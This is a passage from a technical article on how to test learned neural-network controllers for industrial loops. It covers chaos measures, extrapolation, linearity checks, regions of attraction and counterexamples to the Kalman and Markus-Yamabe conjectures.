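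The definition takes the limit as the initial difference approaches zero and the run length approaches infinity. The runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. For the example tank, λ is ln 0.5 = −0.69 where the gain is 0.5, and ln 1.5 = 0.41 where the gain is 2.5.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this exponent for trained policies on seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, getting a two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, and getting a cheetah to run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. The SAC and TD3 networks used tanh, so these results do not depend on ReLU regions. From each of 20 starting states, they followed differences of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten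 steps to keep them small.

On the point-mass and pole tasks, the exponents for SAC and TD3 were negative. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had positive exponents. Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on all seven tasks, from 0.0149 for the pole swing-up to 0.1688 for the standing walker. At 0.1688 per step, a small difference doubles about every four steps. The standing walker still scored 973 out of 1,000, so a high average score did not mean the motion was repeatable.

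When Young and Pugeault changed the starting torso angle of a SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees, the motions separated after about 50 steps and the total reward varied considerably. Adding a penalty for divergence to Dreamer V3's training lowered the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, on six of the seven tasks. The exponent still stayed positive on six tasks, meaning that small differences continued to grow.

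Both the policy and the walker's feet making and breaking contact with the ground could contribute to this growth. Young and Pugeault compared the results with those of a controller that does nothing, which had an exponent of zero, and concluded that the policies affect stability. But a walker that does nothing falls down and lies still, so the comparison can't separate the policy's effect from that of the contacts.

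In their follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute part of the problem to the reward. A reward for walking may score only the torso's height, angle and speed, leaving the other states free to diverge. They retrained finished policies with a reward for staying close to one successful recorded run. With SAC, the exponent for a running humanoid fell from 0.2058 to 0.0040, and on all six tasks it fell by a factor of roughly 8 to 56.

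In the paper's own figures, the largest reduction for PPO is about threefold, although the paper claims about an order of magnitude for PPO as well. The exponent for the walking walker rose slightly, within the margin of error. PPO's low exponents on the humanoid tasks are not reassuring, because its humanoids had barely learned the tasks, scoring less than 100 out of 1,000.

The point-mass and balancing tasks are the closest comparison to setpoint control because they reward holding a fixed position. SAC and TD3 were stable on these tasks, so the results do not suggest that a learned level controller will probably be chaotic. They do show that the training algorithm can determine whether small differences shrink, even on an easy plant.

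### Policies that are nearly linear on their usual path

A supplier might argue that a trained policy nearly always stays close to its usual path and may be almost linear there. If so, an engineer could learn most of what matters from a few step tests.

Some evidence supports this. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that linear policies can solve a variety of control tasks for which other researchers had used multilayer networks. If a linear policy is good enough for a task, a network trained on that task may end up nearly linear. The modest rise in region density that Cohan and colleagues found is also consistent with training mostly adjusting a fairly simple function.

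The number of regions does not show how nonlinear a policy is, because it does not measure how much the gain changes at each border. A policy could have a thousand borders with tiny changes in gain and be almost linear. In the example policy, the two units that make up the term 0.5e switch at zero error, which adds a border but leaves the gain at 0.5. The other two units change the gain by 2 each, and they are enough to make the loop oscillate. The number of units does not show how nonlinear a policy is either. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) uses just two gains to describe a controller with 500 units on a linear plant with a single state.

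Anyone who has the policy's weights can check this more directly by using the formula for Wᵢ to calculate the gains at states recorded during normal operation and see how much the gains vary. For many policies that hold a setpoint, the variation may well be small.

Even then, the result covers only the usual setpoint changes. The example policy is exactly linear for every 1-point step that ends at or below 60%, so a record of such steps would fully support the supplier's argument. But the same policy goes into a limit cycle after a 5-point step to 60%.

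### Outside the training data

Training data determine where a network's gain changes. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks that could have at most 12 breaks in slope. The network used 10 breaks with 5 training points and 12 with 150, and its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from placing the breaks better. Training gives no guidance on where to put breaks beyond the last data point.

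How a policy responds outside its training range depends on the type of network. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear along any direction from the origin soon after leaving the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and saw the same behaviour in experiments with other widths and depths. So a ReLU policy's local gain along such a direction usually becomes nearly constant. This can be harmless, but the policy won't supply a different gain if the plant needs one, as a tank with a square-root outflow may.

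A frozen gain is correct if the right rule is linear and the training data cover enough directions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, extrapolation was much worse when one input had stayed constant during training, or when some inputs had taken only positive values. A control engineer therefore needs to know which inputs varied during training. If the simulator always ran at one feed temperature, training could not have corrected the policy's response to a change in it.

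These findings concern the edge of the training range, which is usually much wider than the range covered by a few step tests. Within the training range, the gain can still change many times.

Rocha and colleagues compared networks with three types of unit outside the training range, again on the curve x². The ReLU network continued in roughly a straight line, giving about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network, whose units level off in both directions like tanh, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network, whose units are a smooth variant of the ReLU, kept growing in both directions but gave only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

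A controller whose output flattens out may be no safer than one whose output continues in a straight line. Once the output stops changing, the local gain is zero and the loop has no working feedback, just as when a valve is fully open. If the constant inflow is even slightly below the draw, the tank will eventually run empty.

Networks with very many inputs, such as camera images, often approach a constant output as those inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that this constant was often close to the best single answer for the training data as a whole. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They did not study feedback loops, but a camera-based policy that behaved this way would drift towards a fixed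 action in unfamiliar conditions. Most process controllers have only a few inputs, so the results of Xu and Rocha are a better guide for them.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) reports tests of reactor control policies on a schedule of three concentration setpoints. Two lay between setpoints used in training. The third, at 0.075 mol/m³, lay outside the training range, and an ordinary learned policy tracked it poorly. A policy in which the network adjusts the gains of a built-in PID controller did better over the whole schedule than both the ordinary policy and a PID controller with fixed gains tuned for the training setpoints.

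Zhang and colleagues found that the policies built on a proportional controller had smaller overshoots and oscillations at every setpoint on their laboratory tank than those without one.

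## Testing at one operating point

At a single operating point, an engineer can check whether a loop is linear by comparing its recorded step responses. If a 2-point step does not give twice the response of a 1-point step, superposition has failed, and the engineer can no longer use a few records to predict the response to untested steps. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, list scaling and addition tests among the established ways to detect nonlinearity in mechanical structures. The same tests work on a loop with a learned policy, provided the operating point stays the same.

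### Fixing the operating point

An operating point depends on more than the setpoint, even for the small example policy of the previous section. At a setpoint of 60%, that policy has a gain of 0.5 for errors of up to 1 point and 2.5 for larger ones. If the draw rises by 0.4 points per sample, the level settles 0.8 points low, where the policy matches the draw. If the draw rises by 0.8, the policy can match it only at an error of 1.12, where the gain is 2.5 and the loop is unstable. Starting from 0.8, the error moves to 1.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.85 and never settles. An engineer who labelled both tests "setpoint 60%" would have contradictory records.

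Real policies can have far more inputs. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) describes a network trained to float a carrier plate above an industrial drive surface. The network receives 150 magnetic field values and six target coordinates 4,000 times a second. Its four recurrent layers have 256 units each, so its hidden state contains 1,024 numbers.

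An engineer can't set the policy's 1,024 hidden numbers by hand but can standardise the history that produces them. Before each test, the engineer brings the loop to the operating point from the same side and distance, then waits for the same time. The engineer then repeats a few tests from the other side. If the two sets of records differ by more than the noise, the policy's memory has settled into two different states, and each needs its own tests.

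The test must also use the version of the policy that will run in service. Engineers usually switch off the random variation in the actions after training. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a ReLU network for balancing a laboratory pendulum runs without this variation once it moves to the hardware. Testing with the variation on would add noise that the real loop doesn't have.

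### Steps of rising size

The engineer starts with a small setpoint step and increases the size. Every step has to end at the same setpoint, because the example policy's gain depends on the setpoint after the step. For steps ending at 60%, the 1-point record predicts the others by scaling:

| Step | Errors predicted from the 1-point record | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
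| 2 points | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, −1, −0.5 |
| 3 points | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | 3, −2.5, 1.75, −0.625 |
| 4 points | 4, 2, 1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 and so on |

The 2-point step is enough to show that the loop is not linear. If it were, scaling would give an error of +1 after one sample, but the level overshoots and the error is −1. The loop still settles, so an engineer who ran only this test might accept the overshoot. With a 4-point step, the loop oscillates indefinitely.

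Increasing the step size in small increments gives some warning of this. After a 3.9-point step, the error peaks at 3.9, −3.85, 3.78 and −3.66, shrinking so slowly that the engineer can see the problem and stop increasing the step. An engineer who went straight from 1 point to 4 would have no warning.

### Steps in both directions

To test a downward step at 60%, the engineer first moves the level to 63% in small steps, then lowers the setpoint to 60%. The errors are −3, 2.5, −1.75 and 0.625, the same as for the upward step but with the signs reversed. Stepping up from 57% to 60% and back would be quicker, but the return step ends at 57%, where the low-gain band is wider. The return step's errors are −3, 2.2, −1 and −0.5, and an engineer could wrongly attribute the difference to the step's direction.

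Some policies respond differently to upward and downward steps at every step size. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* analyses a one-input network without constants, which has exactly two gains, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. If these are 0.5 and 1.5, an upward step on the example tank gives errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while a downward step gives −1, 0.5 and 0.25, overshooting by half the step. Doubling the size of either step exactly doubles every error. A series of upward steps would therefore pass the scaling check at every size, and only a downward step would reveal the second gain.

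### Combined steps

For the addition check, the engineer applies two changes separately, then together, and compares the combined record with the sum of the separate ones. The changes should enter at different places, such as the setpoint and the load.

At 60%, an extra draw of 0.4 points per sample produces a settled error of 0.8. A 1-point setpoint step by itself produces errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the first three samples. Both responses look linear because they stay within the low-gain band. If the setpoint step comes while the extra draw is on, a linear controller would give the sum of the two responses, which is 1.8, 1.3 and 1.05. The actual errors are 1.8, −0.3 and 0.25, because an error of 1.8 is outside the band, where the gain is higher.

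This is the check that engineers are most likely to skip, because the controller has already passed a test of each change on its own. It is also close to what happens in service, where the setpoint can change before the load has returned to normal.

### How large a mismatch has to be

Real records contain noise, so prediction and measurement never agree exactly. Repeating each test under the same conditions gives the size of the noise. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of one reading between repeats, and the engineer averages n repeats of each step and multiplies the smaller record by k to predict the larger one. When the noise in the two tests is independent, the standard deviation of the mismatch is

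σ × √(k² + 1) / √n

Three times this value is a reasonable threshold for the mismatch. If the noise is normally distributed, it will exceed this threshold by chance in about one of every 370 comparisons. A threshold of twice the value would give an average of one or two false alarms per 30-sample record.

With noise of 0.1 points and four repeats of each test, doubling the 1-point record gives a standard deviation of 0.11 and a threshold of 0.34. The mismatch after one sample is 2 points, from +1 to −1, which is well above the threshold. In the addition check, three records contribute equally, so the standard deviation is 0.1 × √3 / √4 = 0.087 and the threshold is 0.26. The mismatch in that check is 1.6, also well above the threshold.

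The noise estimate should come from the repeated tests. Software that fits a linear model also prints error bounds, but these can be too narrow if the system is nonlinear. Schoukens and colleagues fitted a linear model to a circuit that mimics a stiffening spring, and found that the actual scatter of the fitted model was about 1.6 times what the software calculated.

A test can detect a mismatch that is too small to matter. Schoukens and colleagues report nonlinear effects in the air supply of a diesel engine that are well above the noise but about ten times smaller than the linear response. They conclude that an engineer could still use a linear design and allow for model errors of up to 10%. The engineer therefore needs one threshold for detecting a mismatch and another, set before the tests, for how much mismatch the application can tolerate.

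Repeating the test over time also checks whether the loop has changed. If Monday's records match each other but not Friday's, the plant has drifted or someone has changed the policy.

### Exciting chosen frequencies

An engineer can also check linearity by adding a sum of sine waves to the setpoint or the load. A linear loop that does not change with time responds only at the input frequencies, while a nonlinear one also responds at others. For example, a device that cubes its input turns 2cos(ωt) into 6cos(ωt) + 2cos(3ωt), which contains a wave at three times the original frequency.

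Schoukens and colleagues use this as follows:

1. Choose a base frequency and excite only its odd multiples, leaving out a few of them at random. Give each wave a random phase.
2. Wait for the response to settle, then record at least two full periods.
3. Look at the frequencies left out. Nonlinearity that treats up and down alike, as a squared term does, appears at the even multiples. Nonlinearity that mirrors them, as a cubed term does, appears at the missing odd multiples.
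4. Compare the periods with each other. Noise changes from one period to the next, but nonlinear distortion repeats exactly.
5. Repeat with new random phases and at other amplitudes.

One experiment thus measures the linear response, the distortion and the noise. *Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy beyond linearity and stationarity* (2023), a review of a method for testing batteries and other electrochemical cells, recommends recording many periods because doing so also reveals drift.

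The distortion makes a loop harder to analyse because feedback carries it back to the plant's input, which should contain only the excited frequencies. Schoukens and colleagues solve this by relating every measurement to the signal the engineer injected. An engineer can then sometimes find that the plant is linear and attribute the nonlinearity to the controller.

The results also depend on the amplitude of the excitation. The best linear approximation of a system is the linear model that predicts the measured output with the smallest mean squared error for a given kind of excitation. This model is the same at every amplitude if the system is linear but generally changes if it is nonlinear, so comparing the models obtained at two amplitudes checks scaling at many frequencies at once.

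Schoukens and colleagues describe such a test on an F-16 fighter. The test team shook the wing tips with a signal that covered 1 to 60 Hz and repeated about every 41 seconds, and measured accelerations at 140 places. Near a resonance at about 7 Hz, the distortion was far above the noise. When the team raised the excitation from a small to a medium level, the resonance moved to a lower frequency because of friction and gaps in the bolted connection between the wing tip and a missile. Either test alone would have given a resonance frequency that looked clean but was valid only for vibrations of about that size.

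The example policy behaves similarly. With the setpoint at 60% and an error input that varies randomly with a normal distribution around zero, its best linear approximation has a gain of 0.5 plus twice the fraction of the time that the error exceeds 1 point in either direction. This gain is 0.59 for a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 1.13 for a standard deviation of 1 point, but the policy doesn't have a gain of 1.13 anywhere at this setpoint. A frequency test at one amplitude can therefore produce a plausible average without revealing either of the policy's actual gains.

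Tests of learned controllers don't always include a second amplitude. Hartmann and colleagues moved their levitating plate one axis at a time, at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz, always with an amplitude of 0.5 mm or 0.5 degrees. The network remained stable, which is good evidence for that amplitude. They also applied 100 random jumps of up to 0.8 mm or 0.8 degrees per axis, from starting positions across the workspace, and the plate recovered. But they report only the average response over all the jumps, so readers can't tell whether the response to a 0.8 mm jump was twice the response to a 0.4 mm jump. They call the analysis empirical and leave formal stability guarantees to future work.

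Frequency tests take a long time on slow plants. To separate frequencies 0.1 cycles per hour apart, each period has to last ten hours, so two periods for each of five sets of phases would take 100 hours, plus the time the response takes to settle. The tests also rely on a periodic input eventually giving a periodic output with the same period, so they cannot be used on a loop that has entered a limit cycle. For a tank or a furnace, step tests are usually more practical.

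### Reading the weights

Anyone who has the policy's weights can calculate its local gain at the operating point and how far away the gain could change. For a ReLU network, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give the distance to the nearest region border as the smallest value, over all units, of

|z| / ‖∇z‖

Here z is the unit's weighted sum at the operating point. This sum is zero at the border, and ‖∇z‖ is the most it can change when the inputs move a distance of 1. No unit switches if the inputs move less than the distance to the nearest border.

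In the example policy at 60% and zero error, one of the units that raise the gain has z = e − 1. At the operating point z is −1, and it changes by 1 for each point of error, so the border is 1 point away. The step tests could only show that it was between 1 and 2 points away.

However, the formula gives a distance of zero when applied to every unit, because the two units that switch at zero error do so without changing the gain. Lee and colleagues allow for this by treating their distance as a lower bound on how far the gain stays constant. An engineer who gets a very small distance should calculate the gain on the other side of the border before concluding anything. The distance also depends on the units of the inputs, so a distance of 1 is hard to interpret for a policy that reads both percentages and degrees.

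The calculation can also improve the step tests. The 1-point reference step starts on the border, so noise can push the error reading across it. At an error reading of 1.1, the policy outputs 0.75, whereas a gain of 0.5 would give 0.55. A reference step of 0.7 points would be safer.

The small-step result is exact only while the whole motion stays inside the region. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) therefore guarantees stability only for a smaller set within the region, chosen so that any loop that starts in it stays in it. In the example, errors of up to 1 point form such a set, because each error is half the previous one. In a loop that overshoots more, a motion could start inside the region and leave it a few samples later.

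### Returning from nearby states

The linearisation theorem connects the local gain to the stability of the nonlinear loop. Suppose the loop takes each state x to the next state F(x), and x* is an operating point, so F(x*) = x*. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of F at x*. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the loop's modes grow or shrink at each sample. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, the loop returns to x* from every state within some distance δ > 0 of x*. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, the loop moves away from x* when it starts at some states arbitrarily close to x*.

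*Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) applies the continuous-time version of the theorem to neural controllers at the point where each loop actually comes to rest.

The theorem gives no value for δ. In the example, the only eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at setpoints of 40%, 60% and 79%, so the linear analysis is the same for all three. At 40%, the loop returns to the setpoint from every level in the tank. At 60%, it returns from errors of less than 4 points, and at 79% from errors of less than 0.2 points. A tester who knows only that the linearised loop is stable cannot tell these cases apart. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) separately records whether each controller stabilises a linearised simulated arm and the fraction of starting states from which it stabilises the nonlinear arm.

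The theorem does not determine the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to the operating point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) defines this region so that the state only has to approach the operating point over time, not reach it. The state includes the level, any accumulated error and any hidden state.

The region of attraction can consist of separate bands. In the example at 60%, the controller computes an output of 23 for a 10-point step, but the valve delivers only 10. That is exactly enough to take the error from 10 to 0 in one sample, and it stays there. A 7-point step also settles, with errors of 7, −3, 2.5, −1.75 and 0.625. Steps from 4 to 6 points never settle. The region therefore includes errors smaller than 4 points, errors between 6 and 14, and further separate bands. An engineer who tested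 steps of 3 and 10 points would see both settle and miss the limit cycle between them, so a large step that settles does not show that smaller ones will.

A setpoint step that ends at 60% starts the loop from an error equal to the step size, so steps of different sizes test the region of attraction along a line. In this example the line is the whole state space, because the level is the only state. In a loop with a hidden state, steps from rest reach only a small part of the possible starting states. Changing the load while the level is still moving reaches others, which is another reason to run combined tests. Mathematical methods can sometimes find a set that is guaranteed to lie inside the region. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) fits an ellipsoid inside it for a linear plant, and *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*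 (2021) searches for such a set and the controller together.

### What a pass proves

If the operating point was the same in both tests, a mismatch larger than the noise threshold refutes linearity. Agreement supports linearity only for the sizes, directions and combinations tried. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) explain the difference geometrically in *Nonlinear System Identification*. A few points determine a plane, but points sampled from a complicated surface don't determine its shape outside the sampled area, however many there are.

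For example, Schoukens and colleagues' linear model of the stiffening-spring circuit predicted the output reasonably well at the excitation level used for fitting. When they slowly raised the level beyond that, the errors became very large.

Agreement in the closed loop doesn't prove that the policy is linear either, because strong feedback suppresses distortion. Schoukens and colleagues measured an operational amplifier that looked almost linear in the loop. When they removed the effect of feedback by calculation, its distortion at low frequencies was as large as its useful output. This may not matter for acceptance, since the policy will run in the loop in service, but the test result may no longer hold if someone changes the plant or adds a delay.

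### Standard metrics

The checks above test whether records predict each other, and an engineer also has to judge whether each response is good enough. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, proposes a common set of metrics for PID controllers, model predictive controllers and controllers trained by machine learning. They fall into three groups:

- **Tracking:** rise time, overshoot, settling time, remaining error, and two totals of the error over the test, one of the squared error and one that weights late errors more heavily.
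- **Control effort:** the total size of the controller's output, the total amount by which it moves, and its largest value.
- **Robustness:** the gain margin, which is how far the engineer can raise or lower the loop's gain before it becomes unstable, and the delay margin, which is how much extra delay the loop tolerates.

Sarhadi compares six controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle, treating each as a black box. A proportional-derivative controller was one of the two best in an ordinary step test, but it became unstable in a 20-degree step with rudder limits, extra dynamics, a disturbance and noise. A controller trained by reinforcement learning remained stable in both tests. The harder test changed several things at once, so it does not show which change caused the failure.

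Sarhadi's margins are easy to test at an operating point. The engineer multiplies the controller's output by a rising factor until the loop no longer settles. Sarhadi gives a factor of more than 2 as a typical requirement. The factor that a nonlinear loop tolerates depends on the step size. In the example at 60%, the loop tolerates any factor below 4 after a 1-point step, but after a 2-point step it starts to oscillate indefinitely at a factor of 1.33. It would therefore meet the requirement when tested with 1-point steps and fail it when tested with 2-point steps.

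### The local test record

A record of tests at one operating point should let someone else repeat them and see exactly which conditions they covered. It should include every measured quantity, because the controlled quantity can stay within its limits while another exceeds them. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, a pendulum controller trained on a linear model behaved almost identically on a more realistic model, but the cart went past its 0.2 m safety limit.

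For the example policy, assuming noise of 0.1 points, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Identifier of the exact weights; random variation off; sample time |
| Operating point | Setpoint 60%, normal draw, zero error; all other inputs the policy reads |
| History | Direction of approach and waiting time; state of any memory |
| Steps tried | Setpoint steps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, up and down, all ending at 60%; extra draw of 0.4 points per sample; 1-point step with that draw on |
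| Repeats and noise | Four of each test; standard deviation 0.1 points |
| Raw data | Level, setpoint, draw, policy output before the valve's limits, valve position |
| Scaling check | Fails at 2 points: predicted +1, measured −1, threshold 0.34 |
| Sign check | Passes at every size tried |
| Addition check | Fails: predicted +1.3, measured −0.3, threshold 0.26 |
| Settling | Settles after 1, 2 and 3 points; limit cycle after 4 |
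| Overshoot | None after 1 point; 1 point after 2; 2.5 points after 3 |
| Gain margin | 4 with a 1-point step; 1.33 with a 2-point step |
| From the weights | Gain 0.5 at zero error; gain changes at an error of 1 point |
| Claim | Settles after the 1-, 2- and 3-point steps tried, up and down, ending at 60% under normal draw, and after a 1-point upward step with 0.4 points of extra draw |

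## Why passing at every tested point does not clear the range between

The example policy oscillates at a setpoint of 60% because its gain rises to 2.5 for larger errors, and the tank becomes unstable at any gain above 2. An engineer with the weights could have calculated that gain. This suggests a shortcut, which is to accept a policy if the loop would be stable with every one of its local gains held constant. If this worked, enough local checks would also show how the loop behaves after large steps and between operating points.

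### Where the shortcut works

The shortcut works on the example tank, which has one state. Suppose the policy's output is zero at zero error and its local gain is always between 0.1 and 1.9. Its output is then always between 0.1 and 1.9 times the error. At each sample, the new error is the old error minus the output, so its size is at most 0.9 times that of the old one. The valve's limits slow the error's decline but don't prevent it, because a valve at its limit still moves the level in the right direction, by less than the policy's output.

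The argument relies on the error shrinking at every sample, but a stable linear loop with two or more states can amplify a deviation for a few samples before the deviation dies away. A policy that changes its gain at the wrong moments can start a new amplification before the last one has died away.

### Two conjectures

In 1957, Kalman conjectured that the shortcut works for any linear plant in a loop with one nonlinear element, such as a policy that reads only the error. According to the conjecture, if the element's local gain stays between 0 and some maximum S, and the loop is stable with every fixed gain in that range, the real loop returns to its operating point from every starting state.

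The Kalman conjecture is true for continuous-time plants with up to three states and false for those with four or more. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, credit Fitts with proposing the first counterexamples in 1966, but later researchers debated them. In 1988 Barabanov published ideas for constructing a counterexample, and in 1994 Bernat and Llibre built one.

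Markus and Yamabe made a stronger claim in 1960, which drops the restriction to a single nonlinear element. They claimed that if the linearisation of the whole loop is stable at every possible state, including states that are not equilibria, the real loop returns to equilibrium from any starting state. This would cover a smooth policy with any number of inputs on a nonlinear plant.

Mathematicians proved the claim for two states in 1993. Cima, van den Essen and colleagues, in *A polynomial counterexample to the Markus-Yamabe Conjecture*, then showed that it fails from three states upwards. They also give a sampled version, which a reader can check by hand. With d = x₁ + x₃x₂, the next state is

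x₁ → x₁/2 + x₃d², x₂ → x₂/2 − d², x₃ → x₃/2

Every eigenvalue of the linearised system is 0.5 at every state, the same factor as the tank with a gain of 0.5. Yet from one starting state, the first number doubles at every sample and the second quadruples:

| Sample | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.59 | −1.97 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 9.19 | −7.88 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 18.38 | −31.5 | 0.25 | 10.5 |

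This refutes the general claim, but no real plant could follow these equations for long, because the terms in d² are unbounded and actuators have limits. An engineer could reasonably ask whether the shortcut also fails in a loop with an ordinary controller and a modest plant.

### A loop that is stable at every gain and still oscillates

Heath and colleagues answer this with a sampled loop that has only two states:

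y(i) = 1.8y(i−1) − 0.81y(i−2) + u(i−1), with u = −2.1·sat(y)

Here y is the deviation of the measured quantity from its setpoint, and u is the controller's output. The function sat(y) equals y between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that. It is also a small ReLU network, with two units and a constant:

sat(y) = max(0, y + 1) − max(0, y − 1) − 1

The controller therefore has two local gains, 2.1 while y is within ±1 and 0 outside. To apply the shortcut, the engineer replaces the controller by a fixed gain k:

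y(i) = (1.8 − k)y(i−1) − 0.81y(i−2)

The eigenvalues z of this linear loop solve z² − (1.8 − k)z + 0.81 = 0. For every k from 0 to 2.1, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.9, so at any fixed gain in that range, deviations eventually shrink by about 10% per sample. The fixed-gain loop becomes unstable only when k reaches 3.61.

In a small test from a steady deviation of 0.5, the next outputs are −0.555, −0.239, 0.521 and 0.037, and the oscillation also dies away. But if the last two outputs were 1.2756 and 1.0320, the loop repeats the four values 1.2756, 1.0320, −1.2756 and −1.0320 forever.

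Substitution confirms this. All four values are beyond ±1, so u is always −2.1 or +2.1. After 1.2756 and 1.0320, the next output is

1.8 × 1.0320 − 0.81 × 1.2756 − 2.1 = −1.2756

and the one after that is

1.8 × (−1.2756) − 0.81 × 1.0320 + 2.1 = −1.0320

The loop has reached the same pair of values with the signs reversed. Its equations treat positive and negative values alike, so after two more samples it returns to the original pair.

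A loop with only stable gains can keep oscillating because the ratio of u to y changes from sample to sample. When y is 1.0320, the controller acts like a fixed gain of 2.1/1.0320 = 2.03. When y is −1.2756, it acts like a gain of 2.1/1.2756 = 1.65. The oscillation would die away if either gain were held fixed, but the controller alternates between them at every sample, which exactly offsets the decay.

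The oscillation also survives small disturbances. If the loop starts from 1.27 and 1.03, its distance from the repeating values grows to about 0.01 and then shrinks toward zero. A plant that reached this state would stay in it until a larger disturbance pushed it out.

### Why small tests miss it

If the last two outputs are both within ±0.9, all later outputs stay within ±1. The controller never reaches the corners of its formula, so the loop is exactly linear in this range and passes the scaling, sign and addition checks. Repeating these checks or measuring more precisely would not change the result.

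Larger tests can miss the oscillation too. The next table shows what happens when the loop starts from different steady deviations:

| Steady deviation at the start | Last later sample beyond ±1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Dies away |
| 1 | 5th | Dies away |
| 1.5 | 2nd | Dies away |
| 2 | 12th | Dies away |
| 2.5 | Still −1.35 at the 19th | Still swinging |
| 3 | 14th | Dies away |

The starts from 2 and 3 are larger than the oscillation itself, and both settle. An engineer who tested deviations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 would see the system settle every time. The larger starts take longer to settle, but the engineer would recognize this as a warning only by comparing the records with the linear prediction, not just checking that each one settled.

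This loop would have failed a gain-margin requirement, because its small-signal limit of 3.61 is only 1.72 times the controller's gain of 2.1, short of Sarhadi's factor of 2. The repeating oscillation exists only when the controller's gain is above 2.035, so halving the gain to increase the margin would also remove the oscillation. But the example policy at 60% has a margin of 4 in a 1-point test and still oscillates after a 4-point step, so a good margin is not a general safeguard.

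A conventional control loop can fail in the same way. The same equations describe a proportional controller with a gain of 2.1 and a valve that can move only 2.1 units either way. The engineer can see when that controller reaches the valve's limits, but a trained network can have similar corners in the middle of its output range, where nothing on the operator's screen marks them.

The counterexample also depends on the controller being digital, because Kalman's conjecture holds for two-state systems in continuous time. Heath and colleagues conclude that this result does not carry over to sampled loops, even with only two states. The conjecture does hold for sampled loops with one state, like the tank.

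### Hidden oscillations

In 2009, Leonov and Kuznetsov named this kind of behaviour a hidden oscillation. An oscillation is hidden if the states that lead to it do not include a small neighbourhood of any operating point. If the loop reaches the oscillation from states very close to an unstable operating point, it is called self-excited. Heath and colleagues classify their oscillations as hidden.

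Self-excited and hidden oscillations need different searches. Noise is enough to start a self-excited oscillation, like that of the example policy at 80%, so it shows up by itself. With a hidden oscillation, the loop can run quietly for years until a large disturbance or an unusual sequence of setpoint changes puts it in a state from which it starts to oscillate.

A loop can also have more than one hidden oscillation. *Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2019) constructs a four-state loop with three hidden oscillations around one stable operating point. Finding one and designing a test for it would not have ruled out the other two. The paper describes calculating starting states for such oscillations as a challenging problem, even when the equations are known.

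Kuznetsov and colleagues trace the problem to steam engine governors. In 1877, Vyshnegradsky derived stability conditions for an engine and its governor from a linear model that left out dry friction. Whether this omission was safe remained an open question.

### A change of setpoint can remove the guarantee

Heath and colleagues also found loops that settle from every starting state at one operating point but can oscillate at another, even with the same plant and controller. The operating point matters because it determines how far the actuator is from each of its two limits. In one of their examples, the loop always settles when the limits are equally far away, but it has a stable oscillation that repeats every three samples when one limit is twice as far away as the other.

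That oscillation appears when the ratio of the two distances reaches 436/275, or about 1.59. If the limits were those of a valve that rested at 50% open, with equal room in both directions, the loop would always settle. The three-sample oscillation does not exist when the valve rests at 61% open, with 39 points of travel one way and 61 the other (a ratio of 1.56), but it does exist at 62%, where the ratio is 1.63.

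Small tests would give the same records at 50%, 61% and 62%, because the valve never reaches a limit and the linear loop is the same. A new setpoint or a sustained load moves the valve's resting position, so matching small-step results don't show that a large-step result at one operating point will hold at another. Heath and colleagues point out that engineers commonly assume equal limits when they analyse loops with saturation.

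The ratio of 1.59 applies only to that example, and many loops have no such threshold. With a learned policy, however, other corners besides the valve's limits shift relative to the operating point. In the example policy, the width of the low-gain band changes with the setpoint.

### What engineers learned from gain scheduling

Engineers have long used controllers that change their gains. In gain scheduling, the engineer chooses several operating points, designs a linear controller for each, and interpolates between the controllers as conditions change. Jet engines, submarines and aircraft use this method successfully.

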